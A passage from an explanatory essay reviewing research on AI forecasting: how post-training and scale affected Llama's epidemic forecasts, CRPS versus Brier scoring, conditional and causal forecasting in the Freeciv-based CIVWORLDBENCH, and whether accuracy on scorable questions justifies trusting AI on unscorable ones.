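Differences between companies' models could explain some of these correlations, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, two with 70 billion parameters and two with 405 billion. At each size, one version was trained only to continue text, and the other also went through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Each version continued the same 100 simulated epidemics ten times, and the spread of its continuations served as its forecast. The table gives the median CRPS at 210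 days, where lower is better.

| Parameters | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 |

Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse. After post-training, the larger model's error was at least ten times bigger on 63% of the epidemics. Even with the most extreme epidemics excluded, its average error was about 36 quadrillion infections a day, in simulated populations of at most one million. On series that grew steadily without a drop, all four versions had median errors between 5.3 and 6.4.

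The experiment can't show which part of post-training made the forecasts worse, because Meta did not release the intermediate versions. But the experiment makes it unlikely that differences between companies alone explain the reversal.

### Why yes/no questions hid the problem

Merrill and colleagues traced most of the effect to the upper end of the forecasts. More capable models recognised accelerating growth and raised their p90 to follow it, while their p10 hardly changed. When growth stopped, their p90 was far above the outcome.

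Pinball loss, the part of CRPS that scores each quantile, penalizes a p90 in proportion to a tenth of the gap if the outcome falls below it and nine tenths if the outcome falls above. Raising a p90 from 1,000 to 5,000 cases adds 400 points to the penalty if the season turns out mild and removes 3,600 if it reaches 5,000. The higher p90 is therefore better whenever the chance of reaching 5,000 cases is above 10%.

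By that reasoning, many of the models' p90s should have been higher. Across the models, only 21% of measles outcomes at sixteen weeks fell below the p90, when about 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90%. This fits poorly with Merrill and colleagues' explanation that capable models do worse mainly because they overshoot in ordinary seasons, since most outcomes were above the models' p90s. More likely, capable models were better on many seasons and far too high on a few. Three of Mistral's models, from the middle of the capability range, had average errors of about 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and one version of Grok each had average errors above 100,000. Without the Mistral models, the correlation at sixteen weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer significant.

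Yes/no questions limit the penalty for such mistakes, because the Brier score on one question can't exceed 1. Merrill and colleagues turned the models' game forecasts into answers to yes/no questions about whether a quantity would exceed its median. On the four quantities that can collapse, capability then correlated with accuracy at +0.50, compared with −0.51 when they scored the same forecasts with CRPS. With the measles data, they tried thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one.

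Both scores are valid because they suit different decisions. Someone deciding whether to cancel a school trip may need only the chance that cases will exceed some limit, while a hospital planner needs to know how many beds to prepare. But the planner may not want an average score dominated by a few absurd forecasts. Applying CRPS to the logarithm of the case count would shrink the gap between the two forecasters in the earlier example from a factor of ten to about two, and it might shrink the reversal too.

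ForecastBench used only yes/no questions at the time of this work, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026. Metaculus tournaments already include numeric questions. In spring 2026 the bot team did better than the Pros on 21 numeric questions (+3.47) and worse on 63 yes/no questions (−2.51). Those samples are small, and few of the questions are likely to involve explosive growth, but the result suggests that forecasting quantities is not a general weakness of AI systems.

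### How far the reversal extends

Low reasoning effort probably isn't the main cause of the reversal. Merrill and colleagues set reasoning to the lowest level available in all the tests outside the game, which seems to disadvantage models designed to reason at length. However, the reversal in the game was no weaker among the eleven models that reasoned as usual (−0.56, not significant on its own). When the researchers reran three of the most capable models on 300 measles seasons with more reasoning, the errors at sixteen and twenty weeks barely changed, although three models are too few to rule out low effort as the main cause.

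None of the models had tools. An agent that could run code might fit several growth curves and notice that they disagree, or look up how past outbreaks ended. The models were also older than some in the tests described earlier, such as Claude Opus 5.5. The study shows that capability made this problem worse across the models it tested, but it did not test whether newer systems with tools still have it.

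Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes removed the effect. The comparisons used slightly different sets of models, so their starting points differ from those in the earlier table.

| Information given | Correlation without it | Correlation with it |
|---|---|---|
| Country and start date of a Covid outbreak | −0.49 | +0.39 |
| "Communicable disease" (measles, 20 weeks ahead) | −0.50 | −0.08 |
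| Details of a hyperinflation | No change | No change |

The Covid result may partly reflect memory, because a model given the country and date may recall what happened next. Recall is much less likely with the measles prompt, which described the series only as showing a communicable disease and did not name the disease, state or year. The reversal still almost disappeared at twenty weeks. That suggests that much of the problem came from asking models to extend numbers without any context, whereas real forecasters usually know that they are looking at an epidemic.

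The hyperinflation forecasts are harder to explain away. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models directly what was happening to each country's economy, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. While forecasting Brazilian prices from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize" through currency reform, but it followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. The model had the relevant precedent but gave it almost no weight, which is a failure of judgment in the sense used earlier.

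A yes/no benchmark can miss that kind of failure. If general reasoning means weighing evidence under uncertainty, it should include judging how large an outcome might be as well as whether it will cross a threshold. A change in Brier score is therefore evidence about only part of general reasoning.

### How predictable the world is

Forecasting scores also differ from most test scores because nobody knows the best possible result. It is possible to get every problem right on a math test, but even a perfect forecaster can't reliably predict a fair coin toss. If AI scores stop improving, the models may have stopped getting better at reasoning, or they may have reached the limit of what anyone can know in advance.

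The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because the unavoidable error is high and people are already close to the limit. Daniel Reeves argues similarly in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. His main evidence is a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on box office revenue. If markets full of motivated people improve so little on simple models, there may not be much left to predict.

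Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that these percentages look small partly because of what they measure. In the sports data, a model that used the teams' win-loss records beat one that used only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points. The market beat the better model by another 0.4 points, half the gain from the records. The simple model for films already used the number of screens showing each film and the number of people searching for it online, which reveal most of the difference between a blockbuster and an independent film.

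He also argues that sport is a poor guide to politics. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches uncertain, whereas nobody designs wars or elections to be close. In Reeves's sports data, the markets scored about 0.04 Brier points better than always answering 50%. Metaculus' Pros beat that baseline by about 0.13.

That comparison does show that geopolitical questions are more predictable than matches, but it doesn't show how much the Pros could improve on their score, which is about 0.12 on these figures. If the true chance on every question were either 14% or 86%, a perfect forecaster would also score about 0.12, and the Pros could not improve. If the true chances were 2% or 98%, a perfect forecaster would score about 0.02, and the Pros could improve a lot.

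Alexander tries to estimate the limit by analogy. He calculates that if AI improves on the best people by as much as the markets in Reeves's study improved on simple models, it would reach about 56 on the Metaculus scale. If it beats Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety says it beat earlier forecasters, it would reach 65. His third comparison is chess, where computers became far better than people after first beating the world champion. He admits that none of this is convincing and puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass top human forecasters. He argues that even gains of four to twelve percentage points on prediction markets would have great practical value.

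At 0.9 points a month, a system scoring 31 in July 2026 would reach 56 in late 2028 and 65 in autumn 2029. Alexander expects to have a good idea within a year of who is right, and a decisive answer within two.

There is some evidence on whether market prices are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, but it conflicts. Dominus reported that no ForecastBench entry had reliably beaten the market price, as we would expect if the market were near that limit. However, forecasts that combined the AIA Forecaster's predictions with market prices were more accurate than the prices alone, which could happen only through luck or leakage if the prices were already as accurate as possible.

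Brier scores can't keep improving at a steady yearly rate. If GPT-4.5's 0.101 fell by 0.016 a year, it would reach zero in about six years, which would require every forecast to be certain and correct. Gains must also shrink as forecasts approach the true probabilities, because an error adds its square to the expected score. Cutting a typical error from 20 percentage points to 10 improves the score by 0.03, but cutting it from 10 to 5 improves it by only 0.0075. Differences that small take thousands of questions to detect. Models' reasoning could therefore keep improving after their forecasting scores appeared to level off.

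In a simulated world, researchers could measure the limit. Lee and colleagues suggest continuing the same game many times from turn 60 with different random numbers. If the Komi end up with more than 25 cities in 30% of the continuations, the best possible forecast from that position is about 30%, and a model could improve by as much as its answer differs from 30%. A model that sees only the report might never close that gap, because the report leaves out some of what determines the result. Researchers can't use this method for real elections and epidemics, because each happens only once.

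## Conditional and causal questions: predicting what an action would change

A health minister can use a flu forecast to estimate how many hospital beds to prepare for the winter. To decide whether to close schools, she also has to predict how closing them would change the number of beds needed. But nearly all the scores described so far come from forecasts of events that the forecaster isn't trying to influence.

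A forecaster can predict many events just by knowing which things tend to happen together, but predicting the effect of an action also takes some idea of why they happen together. This difference matters for the claim that forecasting measures reasoning.

| Type of forecast | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, P(Y) | The chance of Y | The chance of an American recession in 2027 |
| Conditional, P(Y given X) | The chance of Y in the worlds where X happens | The chance of a recession in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election |
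| Causal, P(Y given do(X)) | The chance of Y if someone makes X happen | The chance of a recession if something unrelated to the economy hands the Democrats the win |

### When a bad economy causes both

Astral Codex Ten uses the 2026 election to explain the difference between conditional and causal forecasts. The Democrats might win because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and the economy might stay bad into 2027. A Democratic win would then be correlated with a bad economy in 2027 even if the win did nothing to cause it.

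Here is an invented example of how large the difference can be. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak on election day. The Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is weak and a 20% chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a recession in 2027 is 60% if the economy was weak on election day and 10% if it was strong.

The economy is weak in 80% of the worlds where the Democrats win, so the conditional forecast is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. It is weak in only 20% of the worlds where they lose, and the same calculation with that figure gives 20%. For the causal forecast, the chance of a weak economy stays at 50%, because assigning the win to one party doesn't change the economy voters already had.

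| | Conditional forecast of a recession | Causal forecast of a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats win | 50% | 35% |
| Democrats lose | 20% | 35% |

Someone who took the conditional forecasts as advice would conclude that a Democratic win raises the risk of recession by 30 percentage points, but in this example the win has no effect on that risk.

With z standing for the state of the economy, the two calculations differ only in their weights:

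- P(Y given X) = Σ P(Y given X and z) × P(z given X)
- P(Y given do(X)) = Σ P(Y given X and z) × P(z)

A forecaster can therefore build a causal forecast out of conditional ones. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out to Astral Codex Ten that an AI system could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes/no variables give 1,024 combinations. No human forecaster would work through them all, but an AI system would need only more computing to do so. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

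The method depends on choosing the right variables, which requires causal knowledge. If the forecaster leaves out a common cause, such as a war that hurts both the president's popularity and the economy, part of the false effect remains. Adding a variable that the election changes, such as next year's tax rates, can hide a real effect, because taxes are one way a new Congress affects the economy.

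### Why real events can't settle causal questions

In 2020 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts of five American indicators, including GDP and total Covid deaths, both for a Trump win in that year's election and for a Trump loss. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* compares the forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2022. Because Trump lost, the half of the forecasts that assumed he would win, including the one for Covid deaths, can never be checked.

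Only the conditional forecasts can be checked against an outcome, and scoring them can penalise a forecaster for getting the causal answer right. In the invented example, a forecaster who correctly works out that the election doesn't affect the chance of a recession would say 35% whoever wins. The conditional chances are 50% and 20%, so the forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by 0.15², or 0.0225, in either case. That is more than a year of progress on ForecastBench at the 2025 rate. A benchmark of conditional questions would rank this forecaster below one who had noticed only that Democratic wins and recessions tend to occur together.

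Randomised trials are the main exception. If a government gives a benefit to households chosen by lottery, the lottery rules out common causes, and the difference between the two groups shows the average effect. But governments can't use a lottery to decide who wins an election or whether a country goes to war.

Most decisions depend on causal forecasts. A mayor considering a cut to police funding wants to know how crime would change compared with keeping the funding constant. Cities that cut police budgets may be the ones whose tax revenue is already falling, so a conditional forecast could mix the effect of the cut with the effect of the city's decline.

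For some decisions, the conditional and causal forecasts are nearly the same. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, says in *Introducing Decision Forecasts* that its system can forecast the effects of a choice when four conditions hold: one person makes the decision alone, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. Under these conditions, learning which option the person chose tells the forecaster almost nothing new about the world, so a common cause of the choice and the outcome can't distort the forecast much. A foundation's decision on a grant may meet all four conditions, but a national election doesn't.

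### How models do on conditional questions

In an early test by the Forecasting Research Institute, around autumn 2025, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the models apparently didn't fully understand what a conditional question was. The blog gives no figures, and the models are now a year old. The researchers who spoke to the blog in late 2026 still thought AI systems were worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. No follow-up to the original test has been published yet, but they were preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

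Astral Codex Ten names FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic as companies that already offer conditional forecasts, but gives no accuracy figures for them. Alur and colleagues built the AIA Forecaster only for yes/no questions without conditions, and wrote that conditional forecasting would take significant additional work.

In the institute's simulated benchmark, which uses the strategy game Freeciv, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing, let both copies continue, and asked models to forecast the changed version. One change switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. Telling the models about the change improved the average score of each of the nine models in the main comparison, by between 0.01 and 0.06. Some of the gains may have come from arithmetic, since a model can improve a forecast of a treasury just by adding 500.

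A separate run with Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, was less encouraging. The model's Brier score was 0.169 on the plain questions and 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing. On the questions about the republic, where the condition made a difference, it scored 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%. The wording of a conditional question evidently didn't confuse this model, so misunderstanding the format can't be the whole problem. Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations, not a full test.

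Other researchers argue that models lack the knowledge causal forecasts require. Plečko (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, found that models perform poorly when tested on the statistics of real populations, and concluded that their knowledge of what actions would change must be limited too. This is true of complete knowledge, which includes what happens when nobody acts. But a model could still know the effect of a particular action, just as a doctor may know that a drug halves the risk of a stroke without knowing how many people have strokes.

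### Three levels in 475 game worlds

The largest test of causal forecasting so far also uses Freeciv. In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 475 game worlds, each with 3 to 10 computer-controlled civilisations, and tested eleven language models on three levels of questions about points in those games. Nine models answered questions about all 1,900 points. To limit costs, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about only 190 of them, chosen to match the full set. At each point, a model reads three reports on the state of the world, usually 40 turns apart, with a summary of the events between them.

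| Level | What the model does | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Gives a range for 11 quantities, such as the number of cities, and probabilities for events such as a new alliance | Later turns of the game |
| Inferring hidden facts | Ranks civilisations on four personality traits, such as aggression, and works out three hidden rules, such as how often disasters strike | The settings stored in the game |
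| Predicting the effect of an edit | Forecasts quantities again after a change, such as the destruction of several cities | Two copies of the saved game, one with the change and one without |

To score the size of a predicted effect, Li and colleagues subtract the model's forecast without the edit from its forecast with the edit, then compare the result with the actual difference between the two copies:

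Score = 1 − (sum of errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the actual effects, ignoring their signs)

Suppose an edit causes a civilisation to lose four cities. A model that predicts a loss of four scores 1, and a model that predicts no change scores 0. A model that predicts a loss of ten is off by six, so it scores 1 − 6/4, or −0.5. A model that gets the direction right can therefore score lower than one that predicts no change, if it predicts more than twice the actual effect.

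The table shows four of the eleven models in the setting where they could see the whole world. The quantity score is 0 for a forecast that extends the recent trend and about 0.68 for the best possible forecast. Guessing would score about 50% in both the trait and direction columns.

| Model | Quantities | Traits ranked correctly | Direction of effect correct | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
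| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 50% | 57% | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 50% | 61% | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 54% | 65% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 56% | 63% | −0.60 |

GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at forecasting quantities, but it ranked traits slightly worse than chance. Sol was the weakest forecaster of these four and the best at inferring traits. Models that forecast well did not reliably do well at the other levels, although Opus 5 did fairly well at all of them.

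The trait results are not as bad as they look. GLM-5.3 was only a fraction of a percentage point below chance, and the scoring counts missing answers as wrong. The traits are also hard to infer from 80 turns of behaviour. When Li and colleagues gave a statistical model 33 detailed measures of each civilisation's behaviour, it ranked only 59% of the pairs correctly, so the realistic range of scores runs from chance, at 50%, to about 59%.

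The results on effect sizes are harder to dismiss. Each of the eleven models took the test in three settings, and 32 of the 33 scores were below zero, which is worse than always predicting no effect. The exception was Opus 5, which scored 0.01 when it saw the world from one civilisation's point of view. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but even when they got the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions in the whole-world setting were more than twice the actual size.

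Li and colleagues blame over-reaction. They found that models changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which were too small or irrelevant to matter much, as for real ones. But random variation between runs would produce the same pattern, because the predicted effect is the difference between two separate answers. A developer could check this by asking the same question several times and averaging the answers.

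According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, its system forecasts both branches together so that they don't drift apart as two separate runs would. In a similar test, Li and colleagues gave Sol a manual on the game, calculation tools and a session in which it could coordinate its forecasts with and without the edit. Its forecasts then moved only about a seventh as much for placebos as for real edits, and its score for effect sizes rose from −0.60 to 0.13. Because Sol received all three aids together, the experiment can't show which helped most.

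In another experiment, models had to work out the steps between the edit and the outcome. On a small sample of 30 decision points, Sol scored −0.53 when it reasoned freely, −0.30 when it first had to predict intermediate game states, and −0.24 when it wrote its own simulator of the game. Writing a simulator made the effect predictions worse for the four weaker models tested.

### Better forecasts, worse advice

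Li and colleagues also tested whether good forecasters give advice that improves decisions. A small model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, played one civilisation and drew up a plan, which it could revise after an adviser commented on it. The researchers ran each finished plan four times over 20 turns in 36 worlds and compared the civilisation's score with its score when the player reviewed its own plan instead.

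| Adviser | Forecasting level, % of best possible | Hidden facts, % of best possible | Effects of edits, % of best possible | Change in game score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6 | 2.8 | 26.7 | −0.66 (−2.70 to 1.33) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5 | 19.7 | 37.7 | +1.28 (−0.47 to 3.11) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7 | 26.0 | 19.0 | +1.40 (−0.26 to 3.00) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1 | 12.3 | 19.7 | +0.19 (−1.38 to 1.69) |

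Kimi was the best forecaster but gave the least useful advice. Every adviser's interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that any of them helped. The difference between Opus and Kimi is statistically clear (1.94, with an interval from 0.55 to 3.54), but the difference between Sol and Kimi isn't, and the intervals aren't adjusted for multiple comparisons. The gains are also small compared with the average score of about 160 points that civilisations reached by turn 210 in longer games from the same study.

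Li and colleagues conclude that advisers who are better at inferring hidden facts and predicting effects give more useful advice. The table supports only the link with hidden facts, where the four advisers rank in the same order as their gains. Sol has the lowest score on predicting the effects of edits but gave the best advice. With only four advisers, one matching order could easily be a coincidence.

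One of their cases shows how a forecast can mislead someone who has to act on it when they mistake a conditional probability for an unconditional one. The player had calculated a 100% chance of losing two undefended cities and decided to abandon them. Opus pointed out that this was the chance of losing a city if an enemy attacked it, not the chance of an attack. The player spent its remaining gold on a defender and kept both cities. The researchers picked this case afterwards because the advice had worked, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

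### Does the benchmark track forecasting or general capability?

Li and colleagues combine the three levels into one index and claim that it tracks real-world forecasting more closely than it tracks general capability. The index has correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with four real forecasting leaderboards and 0.76 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If the claim were right, it would provide evidence that forecasting research mostly lacks, namely that a forecasting measure captures something distinct from general capability.

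Each correlation with a leaderboard rests on only four to six models, and with four, even a perfect correlation can't reach statistical significance in the test used. Pooling all four leaderboards gave a correlation of 0.73 (p = 0.009). This is good evidence of some relationship with real forecasting, but the correlation is slightly lower than the 0.76 with the general index.

Comparing those two numbers also doesn't show whether the game measures something specific to forecasting. To test that, a researcher should check whether the game predicts forecasting scores better than a general index does. Li and colleagues do this in an appendix, using the same models for both.

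| Real forecasting leaderboard | Models | Correlation with the game index | Correlation with the general index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, all questions | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prophet Arena | 3 | 0.51 | −0.65 |

The general index predicts models' real forecasting scores better than results from the 475 simulated worlds do on three of the four leaderboards, and the fourth comparison has only three models. This evidence favours the opposite of the claim, but the samples are too small to settle the question.

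The researchers also cite as support that scores for inferring hidden facts are nearly unrelated to the general index, with rank correlations between −0.03 and 0.11 for traits. The game may measure an ability that other benchmarks miss, but most models are close to guessing on this test, so noise alone could explain the weak correlations. To show that inferring traits is a separate ability, researchers would need to find something else that the trait scores predict.

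Forecasting quantities in the game had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the general index, compared with only 0.34 for predicting the direction of an effect. If that gap holds up with more models, general capability is a much better predictor of a model's forecasting ability than of its understanding of what an action would do.

### How far a game can stand in for the world

Astral Codex Ten defends the use of Freeciv by arguing that the gap between plain and causal forecasting only needs to be similar in the game and the real world, even if one is harder to predict than the other. This assumption is weaker than assuming the two are equally hard to predict, but it is still untested, and the gap could be wider or narrower in the real world.

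The game may make causal forecasting look harder than it is. Models' training data contains a lot about minimum wages and vaccine mandates, including studies of what happened after governments introduced them. It contains much less about this version of Freeciv, whose rules Li and colleagues changed because several of the personality traits had little or no effect in the original. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score for effect sizes rose from −0.51 to −0.28 when it received notes on three other games, so some of the poor results come from unfamiliar rules. Unfamiliar rules are partly an advantage for testing reasoning, because a model trained on the studies may repeat their findings without working anything out.

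In other ways, the real world is harder to predict than the game. The game's civilisations follow fixed programs, whereas people change their behaviour when they hear about a policy. If a government announces a tax on cars for next year, many people will buy one this year instead. A report on a game also lists most of what matters, while a real forecaster first has to find out which facts matter.

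Even in the game, the measured effects are partly random. An edit can change the sequence of random numbers the game uses afterwards, so two copies may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. Li and colleagues estimate that even a model that understood the effects perfectly would score only about 0.39 on effect sizes. Running each edit many times, as Lee and colleagues suggest for plain forecasts, would give a better estimate of its true effect.

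Results from other simulators are more favourable to the models. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which changes the conditions in simulators of real systems, frontier language models scored highest overall. Their accuracy fell in situations unlike any in the history they had seen, and fell further when several conditions changed at once, but their lead over simple methods was clearest in those unfamiliar situations. They did better when they saw more past events. This suggests that models can learn how a system responds to changes if its history contains enough of them, but countries rarely have such a history for a new policy.

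Randomised trials measure the effects of real actions, so they could show whether skill in simulators carries over to real decisions. Researchers could ask models to predict the results of finished but unpublished trials, then check whether the models that best predicted the effects of edits to the game also best predicted the trial results.

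## Questions that cannot be scored: what forecasting accuracy says about them

When some Silicon Valley philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7% and listed 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The forecasts are close, but nobody will know whether they are right until 2040, and the philanthropists have to spend their money before then. All three also drew on much the same published evidence, so they could easily be wrong together.

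If forecasting accuracy measures general reasoning, a good record on questions with known answers should be a reason to trust a system on questions like this one.

### Why some questions have no score

| Why there is no score | Example | What people can still check |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome comes too late | Whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100 | Earlier events that would make it more or less likely |
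| Nobody observes the alternative | How a recession would have gone without a stimulus | Smaller questions that a randomised trial can settle |
| Experts disagree about what counts as right | Whether a research project was worth doing | Predictions that its defenders and critics make |
| The question is about values or concepts | How much freedom to give up for safety | The factual claims on each side |

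People already ask AI forecasters such questions. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which a Metaculus director used the company's new Autocast tool, which takes almost any question, to forecast the question about 2100.

For practical reasons, some questions cannot be scored. In a review of old long-range forecasts, the funder Open Philanthropy found that many were too vague to judge. Others were precise but relied on figures that are secret, untrustworthy, or no longer collected.

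The disagreement among experts is clearest in what AI researchers call research taste, a sense of which problems and experiments are worth the time. Zvi Mowshowitz titled an October 2026 item in *AI #189* "AIs are good at the type of research taste we can measure." A model can be tested on which of two experiments will give the better result, which is a forecasting question. Even after seeing both results, good researchers can still disagree about whether either experiment was worth running.

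An answer to the question about colds can be accurate in the ordinary sense, but it can't be checked until later. No future event could show that someone was right about how much freedom to give up for safety, so a forecasting record can support only the factual claims in their argument.

### Trusting an AI's opinions because of its forecasts

Alexander makes the most ambitious case for relying on such a record. Developers train chatbots to avoid opinions on contested questions, which he thinks is mostly good, but he regrets that it keeps AI out of the debates where better thinking could matter most. He proposes using forecasting benchmarks to identify the best method for approaching such questions, then letting AI systems form beliefs by that method. Their beliefs would then depend less on the company that built the system or the government that regulates it.

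If a voter asked such a system for advice, it would describe what the country might look like under each candidate, including the risk of a recession, and leave the voter to choose. It might tell someone thinking of getting married that the couple has an 85% chance of divorcing within five years.

Alexander is less sure about AI forecasts of long-term, society-wide and very strange events. He expects them to beat the average person's forecasts, but perhaps not those of the smart people a reader already trusts. He asked two systems how likely it was that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it 1% and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. His movement had recently put its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside the range these systems are probably good at. He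 admits that it looks bad to reject the first forecast that challenged his worldview. Other users will be tempted to do the same unless there is an agreed way to tell which questions are outside that range.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasts on such questions deserve any special authority. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted in October 2026, they object to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction because, unlike almost every other number policymakers see, these don't come from a validated model or method. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels. They also argue that a government acting on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, particularly if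 the policy limits people's freedom. A good record on elections and inflation would not provide that explanation.

### How far a good record carries

The inference from "accurate where we can check" to "trustworthy where we cannot" needs three premises:

1. The same ability produces both kinds of answer.
2. The questions that get scores are not a special selection.
3. Training on outcomes improves more than the answers that have outcomes.

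Each could be partly true, so it helps to know how useful a partial link is for prediction. Suppose researchers could somehow grade answers to unscorable questions, and that these grades and forecasting scores both followed a normal distribution. The best guess for a system's grade would then be its forecasting score multiplied by the correlation between the two, with grade and score measured in standard deviations from the average. The table applies this to a system two standard deviations above average at forecasting.

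| Correlation | Best guess for the other questions | Chance of being below average on them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 above | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 above | 12% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 above | 0.4% |

If forecasting accuracy has a correlation of 0.5 with performance on other questions, a system that forecasts better than about 98% of its rivals would probably do better than only 84% of them on those questions. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because an extreme score is usually due partly to luck or to skills that matter only on that test, such as finding recent news.

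Nobody knows the real correlation between accuracy on scorable and unscorable questions, because measuring it would require scores for the unscorable ones. The calculation also compares a system only with its rivals, so the best system could still be of little use for questions about 2100 if nobody can tell what the world will look like then.

### Whether the same ability is at work

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives two reasons why good short-range forecasters may do badly on long-range questions. They can't practise, because they won't learn whether a forecast about 2050 was right until 2050. They may also have learned habits that work only over short periods. For example, assuming that things will change more slowly than you think works well for forecasts about next month but may fail over the next thirty years.

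The best reply comes from forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

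The table also uses a ranking score from their follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions and measure | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, Brier score over all horizons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
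| Nuclear weapons, ranking score at 5 years | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Nuclear weapons, ranking score at 25 years | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Borders, Brier score over all horizons | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On questions about nuclear weapons, the specialists' forecasts were hardly worse at 25 years than at 5. Both groups were well calibrated, so the specialists' lead came almost entirely from better discrimination. On questions about borders, the specialists had no advantage, and the ranking scores fell from 0.86 at 5 years to 0.75 at 25.

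Tetlock and colleagues favour the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular, and that expertise helps most where they are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. For example, a country needs certain technology and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

This study shows that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but the evidence is thin. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, and only three countries on the list became nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The specialists gave each of the three a 71 to 75% chance over 25 years, compared with 51 to 54% from the generalists. The specialists also gave Iran 52%, and Iran did not declare itself a nuclear power. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects on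 purpose and describe the result as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history".

The results only partly support the idea of one general ability. Specialists in subjects with regular causes stayed accurate for longer than generalists did. An AI system with the specialists' knowledge might forecast as well as they did, but Astral Codex Ten points out that the study is evidence only about humans. The blog's ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and have it forecast what came next.

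In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The last of these questions may not be settled until 2097, but a simple rule can still test whether the answers are consistent with each other. If the chance of nuclear use over ten years is p and the risk stays constant, the chance over T years is 1 − (1 − p)^(T/10). The table compares each group's average answers with those the rule gives from the group's ten-year forecast.

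| Horizon | Specialists | Rule, from their 10-year figure | Generalists | Rule, from their 10-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' figures for 25 and 100 years are close to the rule. The generalists' figures rise much too slowly, as if they had anchored on their first answer. Part of that gap may not be a mistake, because the average forecast of a group that disagrees about the yearly risk will fall below the rule, and the risk need not stay constant. Still, people can check an AI's long-range answers for this kind of consistency without waiting for 2097.

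The specialists were more accurate about the years up to 2022, but the two groups gave almost the same figure for 2097, so knowing who had the better record doesn't help anyone choose a number. A single event would also have reversed the groups' ranking. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

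### Whether short-run accuracy shows whom to believe

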